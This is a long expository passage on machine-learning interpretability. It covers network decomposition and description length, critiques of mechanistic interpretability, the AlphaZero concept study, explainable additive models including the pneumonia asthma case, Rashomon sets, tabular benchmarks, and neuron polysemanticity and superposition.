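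The second premise is much of the reason explanations stay short. A model with 10,000 parts has almost 50 million pairs that might interact. If only 50 parts are active on a given input, 1,225 pairs remain, and most of those may not interact noticeably.

Whether the third premise holds depends on how the model is divided. In the last layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention heads' contributions depended heavily on one another, so heads are poor units there. A different division might work better. Sharkey and colleagues conclude more generally that neurons, heads and layers aren't natural units, and that the field has no settled theory of what the right units are.

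Theory gives some reason to expect simple interactions. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently can be broken down into a manageable number of steps, each depending on only a few variables. However, this doesn't show that a trained network uses those steps, or that they mean anything to people. For example, the logic gates in a computer chip are easy to understand individually, but a list of them would explain very little about how a spreadsheet program works.

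### What makes one decomposition better than another

There are endless ways to divide up the same network, so researchers need criteria for choosing among them. Three are common:

- A decomposition is faithful if its parts, put back together, reproduce what the model actually computes.
- It is minimal if it accounts for each input with as few parts as possible.
- It is simple if each part is simple on its own.

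A decomposition can easily meet any two of these criteria and fail the third. Treating the whole valve network as one part is faithful and minimal, but the part is as complicated as the network. Treating each of its nine numbers as a part is faithful and simple, but every input involves most of them. Keeping only h₁ is minimal and simple, but the result gets the fourth case wrong.

Minimum description length offers a way to trade these criteria off in a single unit, the bit. The principle favours whichever explanation allows the shortest complete description of some data, counting both the explanation and the corrections it needs:

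total length = L(explanation) + L(data, given the explanation)

Simon gives an example of how structure shortens a description. Copying out an 8-by-8 array of letters takes 64 symbols, but if the array consists of repeated blocks, naming the blocks reduces the total to 35.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply this to neural networks. The "data" is what the network computes. The first term measures the explanation's complexity, and the second measures its lack of faithfulness, as the number of bits needed to correct it. Since researchers can calculate exactly what a network does, Gauderis and colleagues recommend fixing how much error is acceptable and then looking for the least complex explanation within that limit. They divide complexity into three costs:

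complexity = wiring between parts + contents of each part + effort of relating the parts to human concepts

The first two quantities depend only on the model, so a computer can calculate them. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier that takes 64 inputs and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in the model's diagram.

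| Description of the classifier | Weights | Boxes and wires | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided matrix | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts that share an intermediate step | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| Separate animal and colour parts | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

The last description is the shortest, and a person would probably also find it the clearest. But the ranking depends on how many bits each box or wire takes. At 80 bits each, the undivided matrix would be the shortest of the three.

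A shorter description can also hide the mechanism. In the third version, the animal part still works in two steps. Because the classifier is linear, we could multiply the two steps into a single matrix and reduce the total to 1,136 bits, but the description would then omit a step that the model takes. To guard against this, Gauderis and colleagues also define a stricter kind of faithfulness, which requires the explanation to reproduce each component within a set error. Small errors can still build up. If each of 20 successive components inflated its output by 1%, the final result would be 22% too high.

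The third quantity, human effort, is the hardest to measure. Gauderis and colleagues prove that shortening a model's description improves the explanation only if it saves more bits than it adds in human effort. They suggest connecting the two with a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people tend to find readable, such as sparse ones, which works if the guess about readability is right. The underlying conjecture, which they call explanatory optimism, is that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. It builds on *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract. Sharkey and colleagues are more cautious, and think that description length may be a better target than sparsity alone but that perhaps no such measure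 is good enough.

### Are neural networks too complex to take apart?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject the whole approach. They regard neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. They expect AI to be similar, so they think researchers should start with high-level patterns.

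They also point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. Compression also discards rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Finally, they cite a disappointing practical record, including Google DeepMind's 2025 decision to give lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding learned features.

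The size argument is weaker if the second premise holds, because an explanation of one answer needs to mention only a few parts. Similarly, engineers can maintain programs too large for any of them to hold in mind at once, because they can read just the piece they need.

The weather comparison has a weakness too. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that a few variables, such as temperature and pressure, can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and have short memories. They contrast this with brain cells, which lack both properties. Trained weights aren't interchangeable either. In *The compatibility of complex systems and reduction* (2001), Bechtel replied to earlier critics of this kind that studying a system's overall dynamics and identifying its parts go together, and that decomposition provides the foundation for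 the dynamical analysis.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative is representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model's behaviour. This has something in common with decomposition, since a learned feature is often also a pattern across many neurons. The two sides disagree more about whether it is worth tracing how such patterns arise and interact.

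The objection about rare cases is harder to answer. An explanation can fit every case tried so far and still fail on an unusual one, such as the half-open valve. Researchers can test an explanation on unusual inputs and report how much it leaves out, but they can't test every input. This is a strong reason not to treat a decomposition as proof that a model is safe. The objection matters much less to someone looking for the cause of a failure that has already happened.

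### Is the training recipe the better explanation?

Lillicrap and Kording think people already have a good understanding of how neural networks learn. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but nobody has a comparably short description of the millions of weights that result. They therefore recommend concentrating on the architecture, the learning rule and the loss. In Simon's terms, these are a recipe for producing the network, whereas a decomposition is a blueprint of the result.

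They doubt that a short blueprint exists. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any small set leaves out much that would improve play. Much of what people know about the world is also hard to compress. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but no simple principle generates these facts. A network that matches people across many tasks would have to store a lot of such knowledge.

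However, the training code cannot replace a description of how the trained network works, because the same code can produce different networks, as in the valve example. A rejected loan applicant also couldn't learn from the code which facts had counted against the application.

A long description can still be clear. Each fact about balloons is easy to understand, even if the full list is enormous. If a network stores such facts in separable parts, people could consult a catalogue of those parts as they would an encyclopedia. Lillicrap and Kording set a higher standard, since they want a language in which programmers could write a powerful network directly, without training it. Sharkey and colleagues require only that knowledge of the mechanisms help people predict a network's behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

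Networks may also become easier to compress as they learn. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that grokking, or delayed success on new examples, usually comes with a drop in the network's description length. However, the classic cases involve small networks and tasks with a short rule to discover, such as modular addition, so they are poor evidence about the balloon facts.

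Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether people will ever understand trained networks. They suggest looking for a proof that it is impossible, and also raise the possibility that only a superhuman AI could understand these networks.

### Parts that match no human concept

This last possibility casts doubt on the fourth premise, because a network might have stable, separable parts that correspond to nothing people have thought of. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He hopes that new tools, perhaps based on AI themselves, will break such solutions into manageable pieces.

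Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether experts could learn unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program trained by playing against itself. They took positions where a stronger and a weaker version of the program chose different moves. For each position, they looked for a candidate concept in the form of a direction in the network's activations that scored higher along AlphaZero's chosen line of play than along the lines it rejected.

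They then filtered the candidates in two steps. First, they checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from example positions. To exclude concepts that the earlier version could already apply, they required it to pick AlphaZero's move less than 20% of the time before it saw the examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they kept only directions that AlphaZero's games accounted for better than human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% survived both steps.

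Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2,700, which is close to the top of world chess. They first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, but no verbal explanation, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The puzzle counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

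| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated the bishop to another square. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to that square, but called AlphaZero's version "clever" after seeing it. The grandmaster's score on the concept rose from zero to two out of four. Teaching failed for another concept, which involved valuing space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

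All four players improved, but together they gained only 11 correct answers out of 52, and the fourth player gained one. No comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles in the final test or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The student network's test did include a comparison, and the network learned much less from random AlphaZero positions than from examples of the concept.

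The study suggests it may be too strict to require that someone can describe each part, because the grandmasters seem to have learned some concepts without a description. Learning by example may be less useful outside chess. According to Newsroom America's account, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be unhappy with methods they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues.

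## Additive models and the accuracy cost of readability on tabular data

One can also build a model from the start out of parts that people can describe. An additive model predicts an outcome by adding up separate effects, each of which fits on a single graph. People mostly use these models on tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a named measurement, such as age or blood pressure.

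The restriction rules out most feature interactions, so it could make the model less accurate than a neural network. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much accuracy the model loses.

### Curves instead of coefficients

A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each fixed coefficient of a linear model, such as the €12 per square metre in the rent example, with a curve. If the model also includes some pairs of features, its formula is

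g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a function of one selected pair of features, which people can view as a heat map. These terms resemble the first terms of the functional ANOVA, except that they make up the entire model, so there is no remainder.

The link function g sets the scale on which the effects add up. For rent, g can leave the number unchanged. For a probability p, g is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

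Whether two features interact depends on the scale used. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of log(x₁²x₃), which equals 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃). The features are multiplied inside the logarithm, but their effects add on the log scale.

### How training finds the curves and pairs

A widely used modern additive model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced as part of an open-source package. Training starts by predicting the average outcome. It then fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only one feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. It updates the errors, does the same for the next feature, and keeps cycling through all the features.

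Suppose flats above 50 square metres rent for €200 more than average and smaller ones for €200 less. A single tree that splits at 50 square metres captures this pattern, but at a learning rate of 0.01 the EBM moves each side of the floor-area curve by only €2 before going on to the next feature. If floor area were the only feature, 500 rounds would reduce the error from €200 to about €1.30. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that training can take as many as ten thousand iterations. The small steps keep the model from attributing an effect shared by several features entirely to the one it trains on first.

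Since each tree uses a single feature, the trees for each feature add up to one curve. Ordinary boosted trees, such as those built by XGBoost and LightGBM, can split on several features within the same tree, so they can represent interactions between features that a sum of single-feature curves cannot.

The EBM fits the curves first, then searches for pairs of features. Lou and colleagues developed a quick test for ranking the pairs, called FAST. For each pair, it makes one cut in the range of each feature, which divides the cases into four groups. It predicts each group's average remaining error and measures how much this reduces the total squared error. It tries every combination of cuts, keeps the best result as the pair's score, and ranks all the pairs.

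The valve alarm shows why the cases have to be split by both sensors together. The best curves for the two sensors are flat, so the model predicts 0.5 in all four cases and is wrong by 0.5 each time. Splitting the cases by one sensor doesn't help, because the errors in each half still average zero. Splitting by both sensors puts each case in its own group and removes the error.

### The pneumonia model

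In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a rule-based model trained on the same kind of data had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment. The researchers knew several ways to correct how a neural network handled asthma, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps it also rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too had received extra care. The researchers instead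 chose logistic regression, a less accurate model that is linear on the log-odds scale.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. Their additive model had a term for each of 46 features and for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. Its asthma term lowered the predicted risk, just as the old rule had. This time an expert could see the problem on a graph and fix it by deleting the term or redrawing its graph. Training centres every term to average zero across the patients, so deleting one doesn't push the overall predictions up or down.

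The other graphs revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that this was again because these patients got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no heart rates in this range. Apparently, someone had recorded all normal values as zero.

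The height of a curve is in log-odds, so converting it to a risk takes some arithmetic. A score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. In the pneumonia model, being under 50 lowers the score by about 0.27, being 86 raises it by 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C raises it by at least 1. The table converts these scores into probabilities for patients whose other terms are all zero.

| Patient | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
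|---|---|---|
| Average on every term | −2.20 | 10% |
| Under 50 | −2.47 | 8% |
| Aged 86 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Under 50, very high fever | −1.47 | 19% |
| Aged 86, very high fever | −0.85 | 30% |

The fever adds the same amount to both patients' scores, but it raises the younger patient's risk by about 11 percentage points and the older patient's by about 16.

A curve can also show details that nobody can yet explain. Predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect changes in activity and health insurance at retirement. The second might come from doctors treating patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact of the model. The graph shows exactly how the model uses age, but it isn't enough to explain why age is related to death in these records.

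The repair has the same limitation, because features that often accompany asthma, such as wheezing, may still carry part of the pattern after the asthma term is deleted. Testing the repaired model on the old records can't show that it is better. Those records reflect the intensive care that asthma patients received, so the repaired model would probably predict them slightly less well.

### Where additive models break down

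Correlated features make the curves ambiguous. Suppose a table lists each patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. An additive model could assign the whole effect of temperature to either column or split it between them without changing its predictions. An EBM tends to split it, so each column looks less important than temperature really is.

Caruana and colleagues' second model has this problem on real data. It uses 3,956 features to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted probability of 93%, four of the six largest terms counted inpatient stays over different periods (ever, and in the last twelve, six and three months). Each added between 0.21 and 0.31 to the score. Together they added 1.11, which gives a better idea of how much the patient's hospital history mattered.

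That model also has 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to check in full. Caruana and colleagues instead list the terms that matter most for a given patient. This helps, but the six largest terms for the patient above add up to only 1.49 in log-odds. Going from the average readmission rate of 9% to this patient's predicted 93% takes an increase of about 4.95, so those six terms account for less than a third of it.

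Correlation can also produce false pairs. If x₂ and x₃ interact, and x₁ closely follows x₃, then x₁ and x₂ may appear to interact too. Lou and colleagues expect the false pair's effect to shrink once the model includes the true pair and all the terms are refitted. But someone reading the list of selected pairs could still mistake the false pair for a real interaction.

A model made of single-feature curves and pairwise heat maps cannot represent interactions among three or more features. If the outcome is x₁·x₂·x₃, and each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, then every curve and heat map is flat, and the model always predicts the average. One could add terms for triples, but 46 features have 15,180 triples, and each would need a stack of heat maps to display. The HotpotQA results showed that such interactions can matter in practice.

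Additive models work worst when the inputs are pixels or words. A curve for one pixel shows how its brightness affects the prediction. If a handwritten digit moves slightly to the left, the pixel covers a different part of the digit and the curve's meaning changes. A 784-pixel image also has 306,936 pairs of pixels, none of which corresponds to a loop or a stroke. Words have more stable meanings, but two negative words can still combine into praise, as in "never fails." For an additive model to work well on such data, someone first has to turn the data into meaningful measurements, as specialists do when they measure cortical thickness from a brain scan.

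Even a named column can be hard to understand. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan application rejected because the applicant's income is below 40,000 and their "character" is too low. The applicant can do little with the second reason without knowing what "character" measures. Rossberg and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood each feature, then kept the five clearest of the ten most useful ones. They report that the resulting models stayed accurate, but they have not yet tested whether the explanations help users.

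An expert can reject a model's explanation even when its inputs and curves are clear. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) points out that EBMs' explanations need not be justifiable from domain knowledge.

### Why a larger class of models doesn't always win

A large enough neural network can approximate any ordinary additive model and can represent interactions that an additive model cannot. So the best possible network is at least about as accurate as the best possible additive model. More generally, if one class of models contains another, the best model in the larger class is at least as good as the best in the smaller one.

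This doesn't show how large the gap is, and the gap is zero if the true relationship is additive. It also concerns the best possible model, whereas training selects a model using a limited number of examples.

Suppose the average recovery times of two groups of patients differ by 4 days, and recovery times within each group have a standard deviation of 10 days. A simple model predicts one average for everyone, while a more flexible model predicts a separate average for each group. The simple model is always off by 2 days for each group, which adds 2² = 4 to its expected squared error. But its average is more reliable because it is estimated from twice as many patients.

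| Patients per group | Extra error, one shared average | Extra error, separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 1 |

"Extra error" here means the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable variation between patients. With 10 patients per group, the simple model is more accurate even though it is wrong about the groups, but with 100 per group, the flexible model is clearly better.

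Lou and colleagues suggest that this is why additive models with pairs did about as well as unrestricted ones on many of their datasets. The two hospital studies by Caruana and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who died (or returned to hospital) above one who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

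| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model, curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The table doesn't include neural networks, but the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model. The pairs added less than 0.004 on each dataset.

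### Rudin's case and the Rashomon set

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that it is a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin traces this view to a project with Con Edison, New York's electricity company, to predict weaknesses in the power grid from messy data, including cable records that went back to the 1880s. Rudin first tried a black box, but its repair suggestions made no sense. When Rudin switched to very simple models, the company's engineers could read them and point out mistakes in both the models and the data. Accuracy then rose well above that of the black boxes.

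This is good evidence that readable models help people find errors. It is weaker evidence that simple models are as accurate as complex ones, because a black box trained on the corrected data might have improved too. The interview includes no figures for such a comparison.

The more general argument concerns the number of good models. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect", after the Japanese film, for the fact that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Let L(f) be the loss of model f, and let f* be the best model in a class F. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a small margin θ of the best:

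R(θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class F that belongs to this set. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr argue in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) that when the ratio is large, the set is likely to include a simple model. They think researchers can use this to learn that an accurate simple model probably exists before searching for one.

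Suppose one model in a million is good, and the class includes 5 million simple models. If simple models are as likely to be good as any others, the chance that none of them is good is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. This estimate fails when simple models are less likely to be good. For example, many different networks compute the valve alarm perfectly, but no sum of two separate sensor curves comes close. Semenova, Rudin and Parr therefore prove their results only under certain assumptions, which a dataset with strong interactions may not meet.

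Noise strengthens the argument. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no table records, such as a later illness. Rudin explains that this uncertainty makes it hard to tell simple and complex models apart statistically, so the simple ones can perform just as well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that simpler classes of models tend to have larger Rashomon ratios. On 19 datasets, the ratio fell as decision trees and linear models became more complex.

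Rudin applies the argument to problems with noisy outcomes, such as lending, criminal risk and many healthcare decisions. The argument gives much less reason to expect a simple model to work for recognising objects in clear photographs. As the recovery-time example shows, more data can also reveal a real difference that noise would hide in a small sample.

The Rashomon effect also makes simple models harder to interpret. A feature that matters a lot in one good model may not matter in another that is just as accurate. Rudin therefore recommends examining the whole set of good models to find the features they all rely on. One additive model's curves describe that model faithfully, but they may mislead readers about which features are needed to predict the outcome.

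### How large the gap is in practice

EBMs are often described as roughly as accurate as black-box models. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), for example, cites a benchmark from the software's own documentation in which EBMs were competitive with XGBoost and random forests on several well-known datasets. INSEAD Knowledge describes a broader study, co-authored by Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp, of nearly 100 classification datasets. People could use a more explainable model without losing accuracy on almost 70% of them, but not on the rest.

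Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured a small but clear gap between black boxes and more readable models on eight classification datasets. The average AUC, the share of pairs of cases ranked in the right order, was 0.917 for black boxes, 0.900 for an additive model with smooth curves called splines, and 0.883 for a linear model. Replacing straight lines with curves therefore closed half the gap between the linear model and the black boxes.

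Selbæk and Hammer attribute the other half to feature interactions, but some of it may come from the splines. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found that splines smoothed away real detail and were closer in accuracy to logistic regression than to their own tree-based additive model. Adding pair terms to Selbæk and Hammer's additive model, which had none, might also have recovered some of the loss. However, the black-box figure is an average over four types of model, so the gap to the best of the four would probably be larger.

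They also converted the SHAP values for each black box into one curve per feature and used the sum of the curves to make predictions. This gave an AUC of 0.895, slightly below the additive model's. So a user who explains a black box afterwards with one curve per feature learns about as much as an additive model would have shown. The curves don't show the interactions that the black box uses to make its predictions.

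The most thorough test is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that its maintainers keep up to date. They reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept the 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met their quality standards. They compared 16 kinds of model, including EBMs, and tried up to 200 random settings for each. They rated the models using Elo, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 91%.

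EBMs had an Elo rating of 1,292 and LightGBM 1,532, so LightGBM would be expected to win about 80% of direct comparisons. Elo ratings show how often one model beats another but not by how much. Erickson and colleagues also compare each model's error with that of the best model on each dataset. The best model's error was on average 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. This suggests that an EBM typically has around 7% more error than LightGBM, a much smaller difference than one might expect from the Elo ratings.

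A more recent copy of the leaderboard, on Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, ranks EBMs sixteenth, about 160 Elo points behind LightGBM. That gap gives LightGBM an expected win rate of 72% against EBMs. This doesn't necessarily mean EBMs have improved, since Elo ratings also depend on which other models are included.

TabArena also weakens the argument that restricted models have an advantage when data is scarce. Tabular foundation models, networks pretrained on many other tables, did best on the small datasets. Pretraining apparently offers another way to avoid overfitting a small sample, without limiting the model to readable terms.

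However, the benchmark measures accuracy only on new cases from the same source as the training data. The pneumonia model would have passed such a test despite its asthma error. The benchmark also keeps each dataset fixed, so it can't measure the improvement Rudin describes when people read a model, notice an error in the data and correct it.

How much accuracy a readable model gives up also depends on how accuracy is measured. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared models on two public-policy tasks, identifying students at risk of failing and identifying houses worth at least $645,000. On both tasks, the best black box and the best readable model were within about one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy. But tax assessors may have time to inspect only a quarter of all houses. Of the houses that XGBoost, a black box, ranked in its top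 quarter, 85% were worth at least $645,000, compared with 78% for the best readable model. On the student task, the two kinds of model tied at 77% on this measure.

### Whether people understand readable models better

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understand these models. They recruited 168 people who worked in education for the student task and 168 who worked in property for the housing task. Each participant saw one black box, with or without SHAP scores, and one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression. Participants received a general description of each model and a ranking of its most important features. They then had to predict the model's output for a particular student or house and name the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

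The difference between black boxes and readable models was not statistically significant on either question. Participants even rated the readable models as more confusing. Many assumed that the feature at the top of a decision tree was the most important, which wasn't always true. Bell and colleagues think the extra information may have overwhelmed people.

This is a good reason not to assume that a model is easy to understand because it belongs to a supposedly readable type. But the test was brief, with one question of each kind per model, and most people finished the survey in about ten minutes. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the question about the most important feature confused some participants. A teacher can also guess, without understanding the model, that it will rate a student with many past failures as at risk.

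Bell and colleagues' study included no additive models with curves and didn't ask anyone to find a mistake. Caruana and colleagues' case depends on experts studying the graphs at length and recognising that the asthma term is dangerous. Bell and colleagues' results don't show whether professionals would recognise such a problem more often with an additive model than with a black box and SHAP scores.

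### The work of building a readable model

Readable models used to require a lot of manual preparation. For the logistic regression in the pneumonia project, medical experts divided every continuous measurement into clinically meaningful ranges, with ten for age alone. Additive models can learn the shape of each curve from the raw numbers, which saved expert time and improved accuracy in this project. When Caruana and colleagues gave their model the experts' ranges instead, its AUC fell by about 0.01. However, training the readmission model took two to three days on a cluster of ten computers.

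The experts' work now comes mostly after training. Someone has to check the pneumonia model's 56 graphs, notice which conflict with medical knowledge and find out why. A doctor can recognise that asthma shouldn't lower the risk of death, but a programmer might not. Several suspicious patterns, including the one for chest pain, would have needed further investigation before anyone could decide whether to remove them. A black box trained on the same records would need just as much scrutiny, but reviewers would have no complete set of graphs to work through.

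None of the accuracy comparisons above account for this work. For a model that recommends films, a few percent less error may be worth more than curves that nobody will check. A hospital may gain more from the review than it loses in accuracy, provided it has the staff to carry it out.

Readable models are also easier for competitors to copy. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) warn in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* that this may lead firms to keep using black boxes. If a lender tells an applicant that it rejects everyone with an income below $5,000, a competitor learns one of its rules. Zhong and colleagues propose a method that gives a narrower reason that is still true, such as an income below $5,000 and an age of 20 or under. The applicant may then wrongly conclude that being older would have helped.

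## Whether single neurons are readable parts

Additive models work only when the inputs are already meaningful, so they are of little use for raw images and text. For these, researchers usually train an ordinary network and then try to break it into parts. Neurons are the natural parts to start with because the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, so a neuron's activation is a number the network computes with. Neurons are also easy to study. Researchers run the network on many inputs and look at the ones that make a neuron fire, meaning its activation is unusually large.

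If each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, reading a network would be slow but not mysterious. By 2023 much of the field had given up on the idea that neurons work this way, but in late 2026 several groups argued that it had done so too early.

### How neurons came to look unreadable

Much of the early research was on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google researchers published in 2014. Some of its neurons matched recognisable concepts, but one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. They could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer.

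Single neurons looked harder to interpret in language models. In 2023, Anthropic had neurons from a small one-layer language model scored on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that a rater scored neurons and features without knowing which were which, and gave much higher scores to the features, which a sparse autoencoder (covered in the next section) had found in the same model.

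An OpenAI project from the same year used GPT-4 to write a description of each neuron in the largest version of GPT-2, then to predict its activations from the description alone. The descriptions worked for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%, a figure that *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites. Nick Cammarata, who started the project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this the project's most generous measure.

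A low score on such a test can mean that the neuron responds to a mix of unrelated things or that the description was bad. In 2023 most researchers favoured the first explanation, partly because they had a theory that predicted it.

### How a network can store more features than it has neurons

The theory is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more learned features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In 2022 Anthropic researchers demonstrated the effect in a toy model. Its input x is a list of n features, and the model has to squeeze them into a shorter list h of only m numbers and then reconstruct them:

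h = Wx

reconstruction = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction the model assigns to one feature. Training adjusts W and b to make the reconstruction error small, and errors on more important features count for more.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model stored depended on sparsity, the share of the time that a feature is absent. When all the features were always present, the model stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

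A smaller case is easy to check by hand. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

To read a feature back, the model multiplies h by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If only feature 1 is present, h is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two wrong readings are called interference, and they occur because three features share two dimensions. Here they are negative, so ReLU turns them into zeros and the reconstruction is perfect. If features 1 and 2 are both present, they interfere with each other and both come out as ½ instead of 1. If all three are present, their directions cancel and all three readings are 0.

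The alternative is to store two features perfectly and always guess the average for the third. If each feature is independently present with probability p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) for this method and 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the three shared directions.

| Chance that each feature is present | Error with two features stored | Error with three features sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
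| 33⅓% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.004 |

Sharing neurons among features works far better when the features are rare than when they are common, because rare features are seldom active at the same time. Most things a language model has to represent, such as a particular town or a programming error, are absent from most text.

The two entries of h aren't strictly neurons, because the toy model applies no nonlinear function to h, but if they were, both would be polysemantic. The first entry, for example, changes whenever any of the three features is present. Larger layers have room for many more features to share entries like this. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.32 for 10 dimensions but only 0.016 for 4,096, and the number of directions that barely overlap grows exponentially with d.

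Superposition would make neurons hard to interpret one at a time. The network could have grouped the same features into shared neurons in many equally good ways, so knowing that cats and cars share a neuron would reveal almost nothing about how the network processes either. Many researchers therefore turned to tools that try to separate the features before interpreting them.

However, a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as something people observe and superposition as one possible cause. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features, with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the layer has room for both features without interference. Both neurons still respond to both features because the directions don't line up with the neurons.

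### The argument that researchers misread the classic examples

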